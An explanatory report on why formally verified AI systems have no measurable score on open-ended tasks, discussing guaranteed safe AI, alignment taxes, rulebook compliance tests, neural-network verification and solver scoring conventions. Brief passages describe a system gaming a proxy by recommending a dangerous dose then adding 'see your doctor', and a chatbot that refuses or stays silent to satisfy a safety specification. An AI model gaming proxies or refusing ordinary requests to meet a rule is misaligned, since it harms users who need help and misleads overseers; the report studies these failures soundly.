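# Capability gaps on tasks that have no formal specification

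## Formal specifications and the systems that depend on them

A formal specification defines what counts as correct in a mathematical or logical language precise enough for a machine to check. Chip designers write them for circuits, and aerospace engineers write them for flight controllers. An engineer can then try to prove that a design meets the specification on every input, including those nobody tested. The neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents mostly lack such proofs, though they do far more than the systems that have them.

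The capability gap is the difference or ratio between the performance of two kinds of system on the same work. For chess, it is easy to measure by having the two programs play a match. For conversation, advice or creative writing, the gap is hard even to state, because a proof of success needs a formal statement of success, and these tasks have none.

### Sorting a list and answering a letter

Sorting is the usual classroom example of a task with a specification. The standard algorithms textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, which *What is a sorting function* quotes, asks for a reordering of the input in which no number is larger than the one after it. In a form that a machine can read, this comes to one line with two conditions:

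For every list xs, sort(xs) is in non-decreasing order, and sort(xs) contains exactly the items of xs, each the same number of times.

A program that sorts [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] must return [1, 1, 3, 4, 5]. A machine can check the order by comparing each item with its neighbour, and the contents by counting how often each value appears. Both checks are necessary, because a program that returns its input unchanged passes the contents check, and one that returns an empty list passes the order check. *Another classic mis-specification*, from a set of lecture notes, describes a less obvious way to pass the order check, which is to overwrite the array with the numbers from 1 to n.

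Even the full specification of sorting does not cover speed or memory. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter in the Software Foundations series of textbooks on program proof, gives the time and space its program needs but does not prove either figure. The specification also leaves open whether two orders with the same price should stay in the sequence in which they arrived. But anyone who cares about these properties can add them as equally exact conditions. A partial specification formally specifies one property of an answer and leaves the rest of its quality unstated. For example, "the output is in order" is, on its own, a partial specification of sorting.

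A different kind of instruction is to reply well to a customer who has written to a bank to close her late father's account. The requirements might include using her name, expressing sympathy, attaching the right form, staying under 150 words and advertising nothing. A machine can check most of these. But "Sorry for your loss, Ms Okafor. Form attached. Have a great day!" meets them all and is a dreadful letter. A good letter might fail several of them. It might run to 300 words because she asked four questions, or leave out condolences because she had already asked the bank to stop sending them.

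Adding an exception for each such case makes the list longer but still leaves cases uncovered, because the exceptions depend on what she wrote and how she will take the answer. The list would need a condition like "considerate", which nobody has defined in a way a machine could check. The other conditions are partial specifications at best.

In this report, an open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no formal specification of success. The first condition is not enough on its own, because a task like "Name a whole number above 100" has infinitely many right answers, but checking one is trivial.

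### Specifying, proving, scoring, attempting

People arguing about what provable systems can do often conflate four activities that are distinct in the sorting example. Specifying success means writing down what counts as correct. Proving means showing that a particular system meets the specification on every input it covers. Scoring means grading an output, and attempting means producing an output of the right kind, whether good or bad.

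The chapter in Software Foundations defines a correct sorting function and gives a program, but leaves the proofs as exercises. *Specifications in Practice*, from a course that uses the proof-checking language Lean, supplies the proofs for the same program. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place in an already ordered list. The proof shows that inserting an item into an ordered list keeps the list ordered, adds that item and leaves the others unchanged. The empty list is ordered, so the result holds for lists of any length. The same lesson also includes a one-line Lean check of the program's output on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9], which shows that the program is correct for that list only.

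Writing a specification still leaves the work of proving that a program meets it, and the amount of work depends on how the specification is phrased. For example, one can define a sorted list by comparing neighbouring elements or by comparing every pair of elements. The two definitions are equivalent, but Software Foundations warns that the proof is much easier with the first.

Proving that a system succeeded at a task requires a formal specification, but scoring its output does not. In a human-judged score, people rate or compare outputs without a formal specification. A supervisor at the bank, for example, can rate replies from one to ten or pick the better of two. The letter to the bereaved customer can't be formally specified, so no one can prove that it succeeds, but a system can still write it and people can still score it. The lack of a proof does not mean that the letter fails or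 that its score is zero.

### Trained, analysable and verified systems

A trained network is a neural network that gets its behaviour from training and that nobody can currently understand fully from its parts. Its makers choose an objective, and an automatic search adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on it. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says modern AI has advanced mainly by trying things and keeping what performed well, while scientific understanding has lagged.

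An analysable system is one whose behaviour people can work out from its parts, such as a set of written rules. A verified system has a proof, or a sound bound, showing that it meets a formal specification. A sound bound is an upper limit on the chance of failure that is certain to hold if its assumptions are true. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 15°C.

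A system can be analysable without being verified, though people tend to treat the two as one category, which causes a good deal of confusion. Insertion sort was readable before anyone proved it correct. A tax program with ten thousand hand-written rules may be readable line by line and still contain a mistake that nobody has found. The distinction matters for open-ended work because a system of written rules can produce a reply to the bank's customer, and people can grade that reply, with no proof involved.

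A verified system may also contain a trained network. This possibility is central to "guaranteed safe AI", the research programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out. In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including the model's own uncertainty. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. If the verifier succeeds, the guarantee holds even when the AI that produced the output remains a black box, but it depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one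 in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37% after a thousand steps.

A safety specification need not define what it means to do the task well. A DNA synthesiser that refused every order would satisfy a rule against making pathogens but would be useless. For chatbots, even a safety specification looks out of reach because harm is so hard to define formally. Ammann, who defends the programme, does not think it is promising for chatbots, and recommends it instead for electrical grids, supply chains and other domains that science already describes well.

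### The competitiveness objection

According to the competitiveness objection, developers will not give up trained networks for safer kinds of AI that can do much less. This objection is part of the wider discussion of the "alignment tax", which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines as the extra cost of making AI aligned (roughly, making it do what people intend) compared with AI that is not. The two broad responses are to get people to pay the tax or to reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) lists two ways to reduce it, which are designing algorithms that are easier to align and finding ways to align existing ones. Replacing trained networks with analysable or verified software would be an extreme case of the first.

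*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) disputes this objection, which it summarises as the claim that people will either refuse a method that reduces capability or lose out to competitors who refuse it. It argues that people apply this reasoning too freely, because a constraint can limit one aspect of a system without affecting the others, and is often what makes the product worth buying. That is a fair point, and it makes the size of the loss, and which capabilities are affected, more important. A developer might accept a system that does 95% as well in exchange for a guarantee, but hardly anyone would accept one that does 5% as well.

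Dalrymple and colleagues concede that developers will be tempted to skip any costly safety measure, but they answer that much of the cost of their approach is a one-time cost, because later systems can reuse the specifications and verification tools. They also argue, without giving an estimate, that guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with systems that have no guarantees.

In the discussion under Ammann's post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if people used the most dangerous AIs only on tasks they can formally verify. Much of the debate depends on that fraction, for which there is no figure. A co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answering the charge that such limited "tool AI" is uncompetitive, argued that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns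 solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved just as well. That is true of sorting, but the bank's letter has no formal problem statement to give the AI, so the claim leaves out the work on which the two sides disagree.

### What machines can specify and what they can check

*Verifiability*, a November 2025 post by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, gives a well-known rule of thumb that older software easily automates what people can specify, while trained networks easily automate what people can verify. Writing about jobs, Karpathy argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether somebody could write out the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. A trained network doesn't need the steps written out, but it must be able to practise. This requires that it can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt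 rewarded by an automatic process.

Karpathy uses "specify" to mean spelling out the procedure, whereas a formal specification spells out the result. Checkmate, for example, has an exact definition, but nobody can write down simple steps that lead to it. He uses "verify" to mean what this report calls automatic scoring, which is much looser than proof. One of his examples of a verifiable task is maximising the time people spend watching videos, where a machine can count the minutes.

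Open-ended tasks fit neither of Karpathy's categories. Nobody can write out the steps for consoling a customer, and no simple automatic check can tell a good letter from a bad one. Trained networks can still write such letters, which Karpathy attributes to imitation of human examples and to skill that carries over from other training. He expects creative and strategic work to lag behind mathematics and code, but networks can still do this work, so their performance on it can be compared.

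Karpathy has since softened his position. In an April 2026 talk, recorded in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested that a panel of AI judges might work for writing. He also acknowledged that some of the unevenness in models' abilities reflects what the laboratories chose to train on, so a weakness at some task need not mean that the task is hard to check. A panel of judges would provide a training signal but not a formal specification, so it would bring us no closer to a proof that a letter is good.

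Calculating a single figure for the capability gap requires a scoring convention for tasks where proof is unavailable. There are four such conventions, and few authors defend any of them by name. One is to count the gap on those tasks as infinite, treating the verified system's missing score as zero. Another is to compare systems only on tasks that have a formal specification. A third is to measure coverage, which is the share of tasks, weighted by economic value, that each kind of system can attempt. The last is to have people score the outputs of both systems and compare the results.

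## Why a verified system has no score on open-ended tasks

All four conventions stand in for a score that a verifier can't produce without a formal specification. A verifier that has the definition of sorting can prove that insertion sort is correct on every list, so the program scores 100%. But for a program that writes letters, with no definition of a good letter, the verifier has nothing to prove and reports neither a pass nor a failure.

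Nobody can build a system that is proved to write good letters, however long they work on it. The category of such systems is therefore empty and has no average score. Anyone who lists its score as zero in a comparison is choosing that number, not measuring it.

A verified system can still write a letter. An engineer could prove that a template-based program never prints another customer's account number, and people could grade its reply to a bereaved customer. The grade would reflect how the letter reads. The proof can't supply that score because it covers only account numbers.

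### "Never give harmful advice"

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications of what a chatbot must not do, but they use the rule that it should never give harmful advice as an example of how hard such specifications are to write.

If a chatbot suggests ibuprofen for a headache, that advice is fine for most people but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. A definition of harmful advice therefore needs more than the text of the reply. It needs a world model detailed enough to predict what will happen to the particular reader.

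A developer could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. The definition then no longer depends on the reader's medical history, but the verifier needs a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box network. The rule is also much weaker, because a chatbot that knew nothing about medicine could recommend anything, since it would not believe the advice was harmful.

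Even with perfect predictions, people would disagree about which outcomes count as harm. Someone who leaves a secure job on a chatbot's advice and earns less but is happier may or may not have been harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate for this reason, and they expect similar trouble with rules against lying or rules requiring a system to follow instructions. Whoever writes a formal definition has to decide the disputed cases.

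The usual substitute for a formal specification is a proxy, something easier to measure that normally goes along with what people care about. For medical advice, the proxy might be whether the reply tells the reader to see a doctor. Careful replies often do, so the proxy could work well on ordinary conversations. But a system optimised for that proxy can recommend a dangerous dose and add "see your doctor" at the end. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for systems that are good at optimising or planning.

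They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should optimise, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is true, but a rough target is enough to train a useful chatbot, whereas a proof is only as good as the definition it relies on.

The proposed applications of guaranteed safe AI vary a lot in how easily they can be formally specified. For translating code between programming languages, the specification is that the old and new programs are equivalent, which engineers can already formalise in simple cases. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification includes "precise and effective treatment recommendations". That is an English description of what a formal specification would have to capture, and most of the work would be in replacing it with a formal one.

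### The ladder of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below adds an example of each level for the bank's chatbot.

| Level | Kind of specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The bank sets no rules |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences | Staff read sample replies and say whether they seem safe |
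| 2 | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A second model applies the rule "do not give harmful advice" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No reply contains another customer's account number |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | If a message asks whether the sender is talking to a machine, the reply says yes; a trained network recognises the question |
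| 5 | A specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | AI drafts thousands of rules and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | A full formal definition of harm to a customer |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The definition also covers what makes a letter considerate |

Conversation as a whole is currently at levels 1 and 2. Developers have people judge replies, and they write rulebooks in ordinary language for models to interpret. Some narrow properties of conversation reach levels 3 and 4. Only level 7 covers the quality of a reply, because the levels below it concern safety. Specifying a good condolence letter wouldn't require all of level 7, but the specification would still have to cover much of what people want from one another.

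### How far models agree about a written rulebook

The more consistently readers agree on what a plain-English rulebook counts as acceptable, the closer it is to a specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests this agreement on OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

Twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving honest business advice. Their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then each received the complete rulebook, a request and a reply from an OpenAI model, and judged whether the reply complied.

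Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The requests were deliberately difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often about everyday ones. All three judges are now old models.

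Better judges would not remove all of the disagreement, though, because much of it is about what the rules mean. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The rulebook requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether an omission can violate it. When Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements themselves, they attributed most of them to differences of interpretation rather than oversight.

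They also found rules that conflict outright. For example, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions can clash with safety restrictions when a request could serve either research or misuse. If two rules conflict on some request, no reply satisfies both, so a verifier given a perfect translation of the rulebook into logic could prove only that no chatbot can meet it.

### The chatbot that never replies

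Suppose that somebody overcame all these problems and wrote a flawless formal definition of harmful advice. The safety specification would be short:

For every message m, reply(m) contains no harmful advice.

A program that returns an empty reply to every message meets this specification, and the proof takes one line. Like the order check that an empty list passes, the specification is incomplete. It doesn't require the reply to be good, and nobody has a formal definition of a good reply.

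A rule against empty replies is only a partial repair. It excludes the silent chatbot but allows one that answers everything with "I can't help with that." Rulebooks in plain English have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, yet the judges rated all the replies as equally compliant.

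Silence is sometimes harmful, as when a user writes that a child has swallowed bleach. A definition of harm that included failures to help would rule out the silent chatbot. But it would also have to specify what the chatbot should say and how good the answer must be, which would turn the safety specification into a specification of the task.

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One such condition requires that an AI have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. That might suit a program that proves theorems, but people ask for advice because they want it to influence what they do. For conversation, the conditions that are easiest to state tend to exclude useful replies along with harmful ones.

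### Whether language models can supply the specification

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, says that he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates over-claim. He argues that the guaranteed safe AI programme moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for present verification tools. He doubts that replacing trained networks with verified software will work for the things machine learning does best, because he doubts that explicit software will perform better at them. He is happy to use such software wherever it does perform better, but expects that some tasks will remain where it does not.

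Other critics argue that AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but that the hardest steps come earlier, when someone has to model the situation and define success. For misinformation, a developer would need to know whether the reader of a chatbot's reply will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

A co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper replied that language models will do much of this earlier work too. Engineers already have precise rules for building bridges, and a language like Lean can express them. Language models are getting good at turning textbooks and manuals into formal statements, so the co-author expects all scientific and engineering knowledge to be formalized quickly. Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want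 the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and still build a bad one, because the rules are only a proxy for a good bridge.

The two sides disagree less about conversation than they seem to, since the co-author says the main targets are more mundane, such as software and hardware that attackers cannot exploit. On machines that synthesise DNA, for example, Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The co-author answered that the machine need only check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. That is a good answer for DNA, because matching a list is easy to formalise and an approved list is still useful. The same approach to conversation would restrict a chatbot to a list of approved replies, making it roughly as limited as a telephone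 menu.

Tests of the prediction about translation gave mixed results in 2026, with the best results on short statements. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports a method for formalising statements of conditions that should hold in a program. The method correctly formalised 89.7% of the statements in the paper's main dataset with one openly available model and 75.7% with another. It did worse on wrong or misleading statements, apparently because the models tend to write conditions that look valid.

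Whole systems are much harder to specify. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system behaves over time. The strongest model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it received the names the specification had to use. Every model wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so a well-formed specification may still describe the wrong thing.

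A wrong specification is dangerous because a faulty program can still be proved to meet it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, built a test from 1,403 short C programs, 903 of them faulty. They gave models the English requirement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a faulty program. Sometimes the models' specifications let faulty programs pass, either because they were too weak to expose the mistake or because the model had copied the mistake into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. The formal specifications were also worse predictors of whether a program met its requirement than a model's reasoning about the code in ordinary language.

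*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can catch specifications that don't match their requirements. In one case, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification describes the array without its last element, so a program that removes the wrong element passes verification. In the part of the collection that uses the language Dafny, all 182 defective pairs of requirement and specification pass verification. A model that saw the requirement and specification together scored between 80% and 84%, averaging its success rates on faithful and defective pairs. The score rose to between 88% and 93% when one model translated the specification back into English without seeing the requirement and a second model compared the two English texts.

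Stronger models will probably do better on all these tests. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes earlier work in which model-written conditions caught one in eight real bugs in large Java projects, and GPT-4 wrote much better conditions than GPT-3.5. The co-author's forecast is therefore plausible for engineering, but the last step is still to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and no verifier can do that.

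Open-ended tasks also lack a right formal answer, a problem that better translation does not solve. All these tests start from requirements that have one, such as removing the first element, so the researchers can mark a translation as faithful or not. For "Write her a considerate letter", a model could produce a thousand pages of logic defining "considerate", and the only way to check them would be to ask people to judge letters that the definition accepts and rejects.

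A developer can get a machine-checkable statement about good letters today by training a second network to predict how people will rate a letter, then requiring a predicted rating above nine out of ten. A trained network is a mathematical function, so this requirement is exact, and one could in principle prove that a system meets it. But the proof would only show that the network predicts high ratings for the letters. Dalrymple and colleagues list several problems with learning specifications this way. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit many different accounts of what people want, and the learned function is usually uninterpretable. It is also a proxy, so a system that optimises against it may find letters that the network rates highly but people dislike.

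### What a partial specification can guarantee

Researchers have had more success with single properties of conversation. The most studied is that a chatbot should admit to being a machine when someone asks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes this as a requirement of recent EU legislation. The rule is about as simple as a rule for conversation can be, but although the reply can be a fixed sentence, it is difficult to recognise the question.

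Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" and a similar number of messages that resemble the question but need a different answer. Commercial assistants of the time often failed to confirm that they were machines. Even the rule that a system should confirm this when asked has disputed edge cases. The dataset puts these in a third class, which *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) describes as messages where it is unclear whether a scripted admission would be appropriate.

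A chatbot that always complied would have to recognise the question every time. *ANTONIO* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 93% for a small network trained on this collection. Accuracy on a list of examples does not guarantee accuracy on other phrasings, so researchers have tried to prove that such networks also recognise untested phrasings.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain how this works. An embedding turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which represents a point in a space with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings should be near each other. The researchers draw a box around each known way of asking the question, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the right label to every point in the box. Two percentages matter: the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds, and the share of new rewordings of the question that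 fall inside any box. The second matters because a proof about a box that contains no other sentences is of little use.

| Boxes for "Are you a robot?" | Boxes proved | Rewordings inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| One large box around nearly all the sentences | 0.00% | 50.91% |
| Box around each sentence and some variants of it | 11.69% | 47.67% |
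| The same boxes, after special training | 45.12% | 47.67% |

The first three rows show a severe trade-off. Tiny cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no rewordings, a result that *ANTONIO* calls "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Larger boxes contain many more rewordings, but the proofs fail. Casadio and colleagues got better results by shaping each box around actual variants of a sentence and using a more precise verifier. They then trained the network on the most difficult points inside such boxes, which raised the share of successful proofs from about 12% to 45%. More than half of the rewordings still fell outside every box, so no proof about the boxes could cover them. For a second network, which recognises medical questions, the best result proved 88.41% of boxes, which contained 28.74% of the rewordings.

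These proofs are about points in the embedding space, and a point can represent the wrong sentence. In one message in the study, the writer says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the recipient is a machine. If the embedding places both sentences in the same box, a successful proof guarantees that the network will get the reworded sentence wrong.

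A network could also pass by labelling every message as "asks whether I am a robot", because the boxes in the table all surround sentences that do ask the question. A chatbot built on that network would answer every message by saying it is a machine. Casadio and colleagues also report accuracy on ordinary messages to guard against this, but that check is a test on examples and carries no guarantee.

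*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) suggests using such verified networks as filters for larger language systems. A filter could pass most messages to an ordinary chatbot and send a scripted answer when it recognised the question about being a machine. The 2026 competition uses the same two collections, of robot questions and medical questions, and its report notes that researchers have not yet agreed on common benchmarks for verifying language systems. In the bank's case, the filter would guarantee an honest answer to some phrasings of one question, but the unverified chatbot would still write the reply about the late father's account.

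## The case for counting the gap as infinite

A program that sorts lists can't discuss a late father's account with his daughter, and a bank that bought a thousand copies of it would still have no reply to send her. The trained network's performance on this task is above zero and the sorting program's is zero, so dividing the first by the second gives no finite answer. Calling the gap infinite is a convention, but a fairly natural one, because any finite ratio suggests that enough copies of the weaker system could replace the stronger one.

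*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes a measure that fits this reasoning. It measures the tax as the extra computing a more aligned model needs to match the original's performance. If the aligned model catches up by writing two answers and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. The post doesn't discuss a model that can never catch up, but by its definition such a model would have no finite tax. AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?* comes closer. It describes an extreme case, "Max Tax", in which an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless. The article places the expected tax between that extreme and zero. Neither source applies the idea to verified systems and conversation.

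The argument is strongest for verified systems that can't produce a reply at all. The template-based program whose proof covers only account numbers does produce a reply, which people might rate two out of ten. If that reply scores zero because nobody has proved it good, the trained network's reply should also score zero, because it has no such proof either. The ratio of the two scores is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

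### How researchers compare solvers that fail

Researchers who compare solvers have dealt with missing scores for decades. A solver is a program that searches for the answer to a precisely stated problem, such as whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Some runs never finish, so researchers need a rule for scoring runs that have no completion time.

A plain average is a poor way to compare algorithms when some runs never finish. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) describes two algorithms run on 100 problems. Algorithm A solves 99 of them in a second each and gets stuck on the last, while Algorithm B gets stuck on all 100. If the stuck runs never end, both algorithms have an infinite average runtime, even though almost anyone would prefer A.

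Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, point out that dropping every problem on which some solver failed is no better, because it penalises the most reliable solvers. They propose a plot called a performance profile. For each problem p and solver s, they divide the solver's time by the best time that any solver achieved on that problem:

r(p, s) = time of s on p / best time on p

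The fastest solver has a ratio of 1, and one that takes three times as long has a ratio of 3. A solver that fails receives a value r_M, which is larger than any ratio from a successful run. The profile then gives, for each factor τ, the share of problems that the solver finishes within τ times the best time:

ρ(τ) = number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ / number of problems

Here is an invented example with two solvers and four problems:

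| Problem | Time of A | Time of B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 20 s | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 s | 30 s | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 s | 20 s | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | fails | 100 s | r_M | 1 |

B's average ratio is 1.75. A's average depends on r_M: it is 3.75 if r_M is 10, about 251 if r_M is 1,000, and infinite if r_M is infinite. A's profile is the same in all three cases because its calculation doesn't use the exact value of r_M. A is the fastest on half the problems and within a factor of 3 on three quarters of them, and the failure keeps the curve at three quarters for every larger factor below r_M.

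The height at which the curve flattens is the share of problems the solver can solve at all. On one set of optimisation problems, Dolan and Moré found that the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61%, while SNOPT solved the most, over 90%. A single average would have hidden the choice between speed and reliability. Performance profiles are still among the most widely used tools for such comparisons, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

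Another solution is to invert the fraction. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) describes a score from planning competitions that divides the value of the best known solution by the value of the solver's own, or gives zero if the solver finds no solution. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so averages stay finite. By the same method, a verified system that can't converse achieves 0% of the trained network's performance. That describes the same failure as an infinite gap, but people can average it with results on other tasks.

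### Penalised average runtime

Solver competitions usually need a single number for each entrant, and many use penalised average runtime, or PAR. The organisers set a time limit T and count each failure as k times that limit:

PAR-k = (total time on solved problems + k × T × number of failures) / number of problems

The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists a limit of 5,000 seconds and a penalty factor k of 2 for the 2026 contest between solvers of logical formulas, so a failure counted as 10,000 seconds. The 10,000 is not a measured time, because the organisers stop a solver at 5,000 seconds and nobody knows whether it would have finished a second later or never.

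*ParamILS* (2014) requires only that the multiple be at least 1. *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (2023) is rare in trying to justify a particular value. It compares the slowest and fastest ways of solving each problem, finds a mean ratio of 9.18 on the harder problems, and cites this as support for a multiple of 10. But across all the problems that every method solved, the mean ratio was 13.06 and the median 4.91, so the same data could support 13 or 5.

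The size of the penalty for an unsolved problem can change a ranking. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) tests solvers on problems with yes-or-no variables and whole-number weights. This year its organisers switched the main ranking from the number of problems solved to PAR-2. In one of the two main tracks, the third-placed solver solved 393 of 492 problems and the sixth-placed solver solved 398, but more slowly. If each unsolved problem had counted as 10 times the time limit instead of twice, the two would have swapped places. As the multiple grows, the ranking approaches a simple count of problems solved. With an infinite multiple, however, every entrant would tie, because each failed to solve at least one problem.

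The size of the gap changes with the multiple even when the order of the methods doesn't. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods under multiples of 1, 2 and 10, and ranks them in the same order each time. But the worst method's score is 3.6 times the best one's under a multiple of 1, 4.4 times under 2 and 5.3 times under 10.

A defender of the infinite gap could fairly object that finite penalties make very weak systems look too close to strong ones. DivingFalconSolver, an entrant in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, handles only one type of puzzle and solved 5 of the 585 problems in the other main track. The winner solved 369, about 74 times as many, but its PAR-2 score was only 2.6 times better. A larger penalty multiple would not raise that figure above 2.7, because the winner failed on 216 problems.

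Graham and colleagues argue that the right score depends on what the user gains from an answer and how long they can wait. When they re-scored a track of the 2021 SAT Competition under several plausible assumptions about these, each produced a different top three. They also note that a run may take forever, but the user's loss is limited because people eventually give up and use a backup plan. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that the gap is infinite in any sense a buyer would care about. A bank without a chatbot can pay staff to write its letters, and its loss is then roughly the cost of the staff.

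### An impossibility proof for safe and trusted systems

A recent theorem seems to support the infinite gap, because it identifies questions that a system with a certain guarantee can never answer, however much computing it has. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider systems that may either answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

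- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, so it always answers correctly or abstains.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

An earlier version of *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once, as it defines those terms. The 2026 version replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fit the definitions better.

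The proof adapts the work of Gödel and Turing on the limits of logic and computation. In its simplest form, it starts with a system A that reads a program and answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now someone writes a program G with these instructions:

1. Ask A whether G halts.
2. If A answers "halts", loop forever.
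3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "halts", G would loop forever and the answer would be false, so a safe A can't give it. G therefore reaches the third step and stops. That makes "does not halt" false as well, so A has to answer "don't know". But anyone who trusts A to be safe can use this argument to prove that G halts. They need that trust to rule out the loop. Training a new version of A to handle G doesn't solve the problem, because someone can write another G about the new version.

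Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. In the second problem, the network can be finite, and the system then needs almost as many steps as the network's size, while a person can give a proof whose length stays fixed as the network grows. The ratio of steps to proof length is therefore finite for any given network but grows without limit as networks get larger.

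All these tasks have exact right answers, and the definitions depend on that. A condolence letter is not true or false, and none is provably correct. A system that never wrote one could therefore still count as an AGI under this definition, so the theorem can't establish how far verified systems lag on open-ended tasks.

The result applies to any program, including a language model, so it doesn't show that trained networks do better. A chatbot can't correctly say whether the version of G written about itself halts. If it answers "halts", it is wrong, and if it answers anything else, it fails to recognize that G halts. The result is also about the worst case, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

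### What an infinite gap hides

Suppose engineers improve a verified letter-writing program until people rate its replies six out of ten instead of two. If the program scores zero because it has no proof of quality, the gap is infinite both before and after the improvement. A single infinite ratio also makes the average over many tasks infinite. A verified system could beat the trained network at sorting, scheduling and circuit design and still have an infinite average gap because of conversation. The result would not help a developer decide whether to give up 5% or 95% of a product's usefulness.

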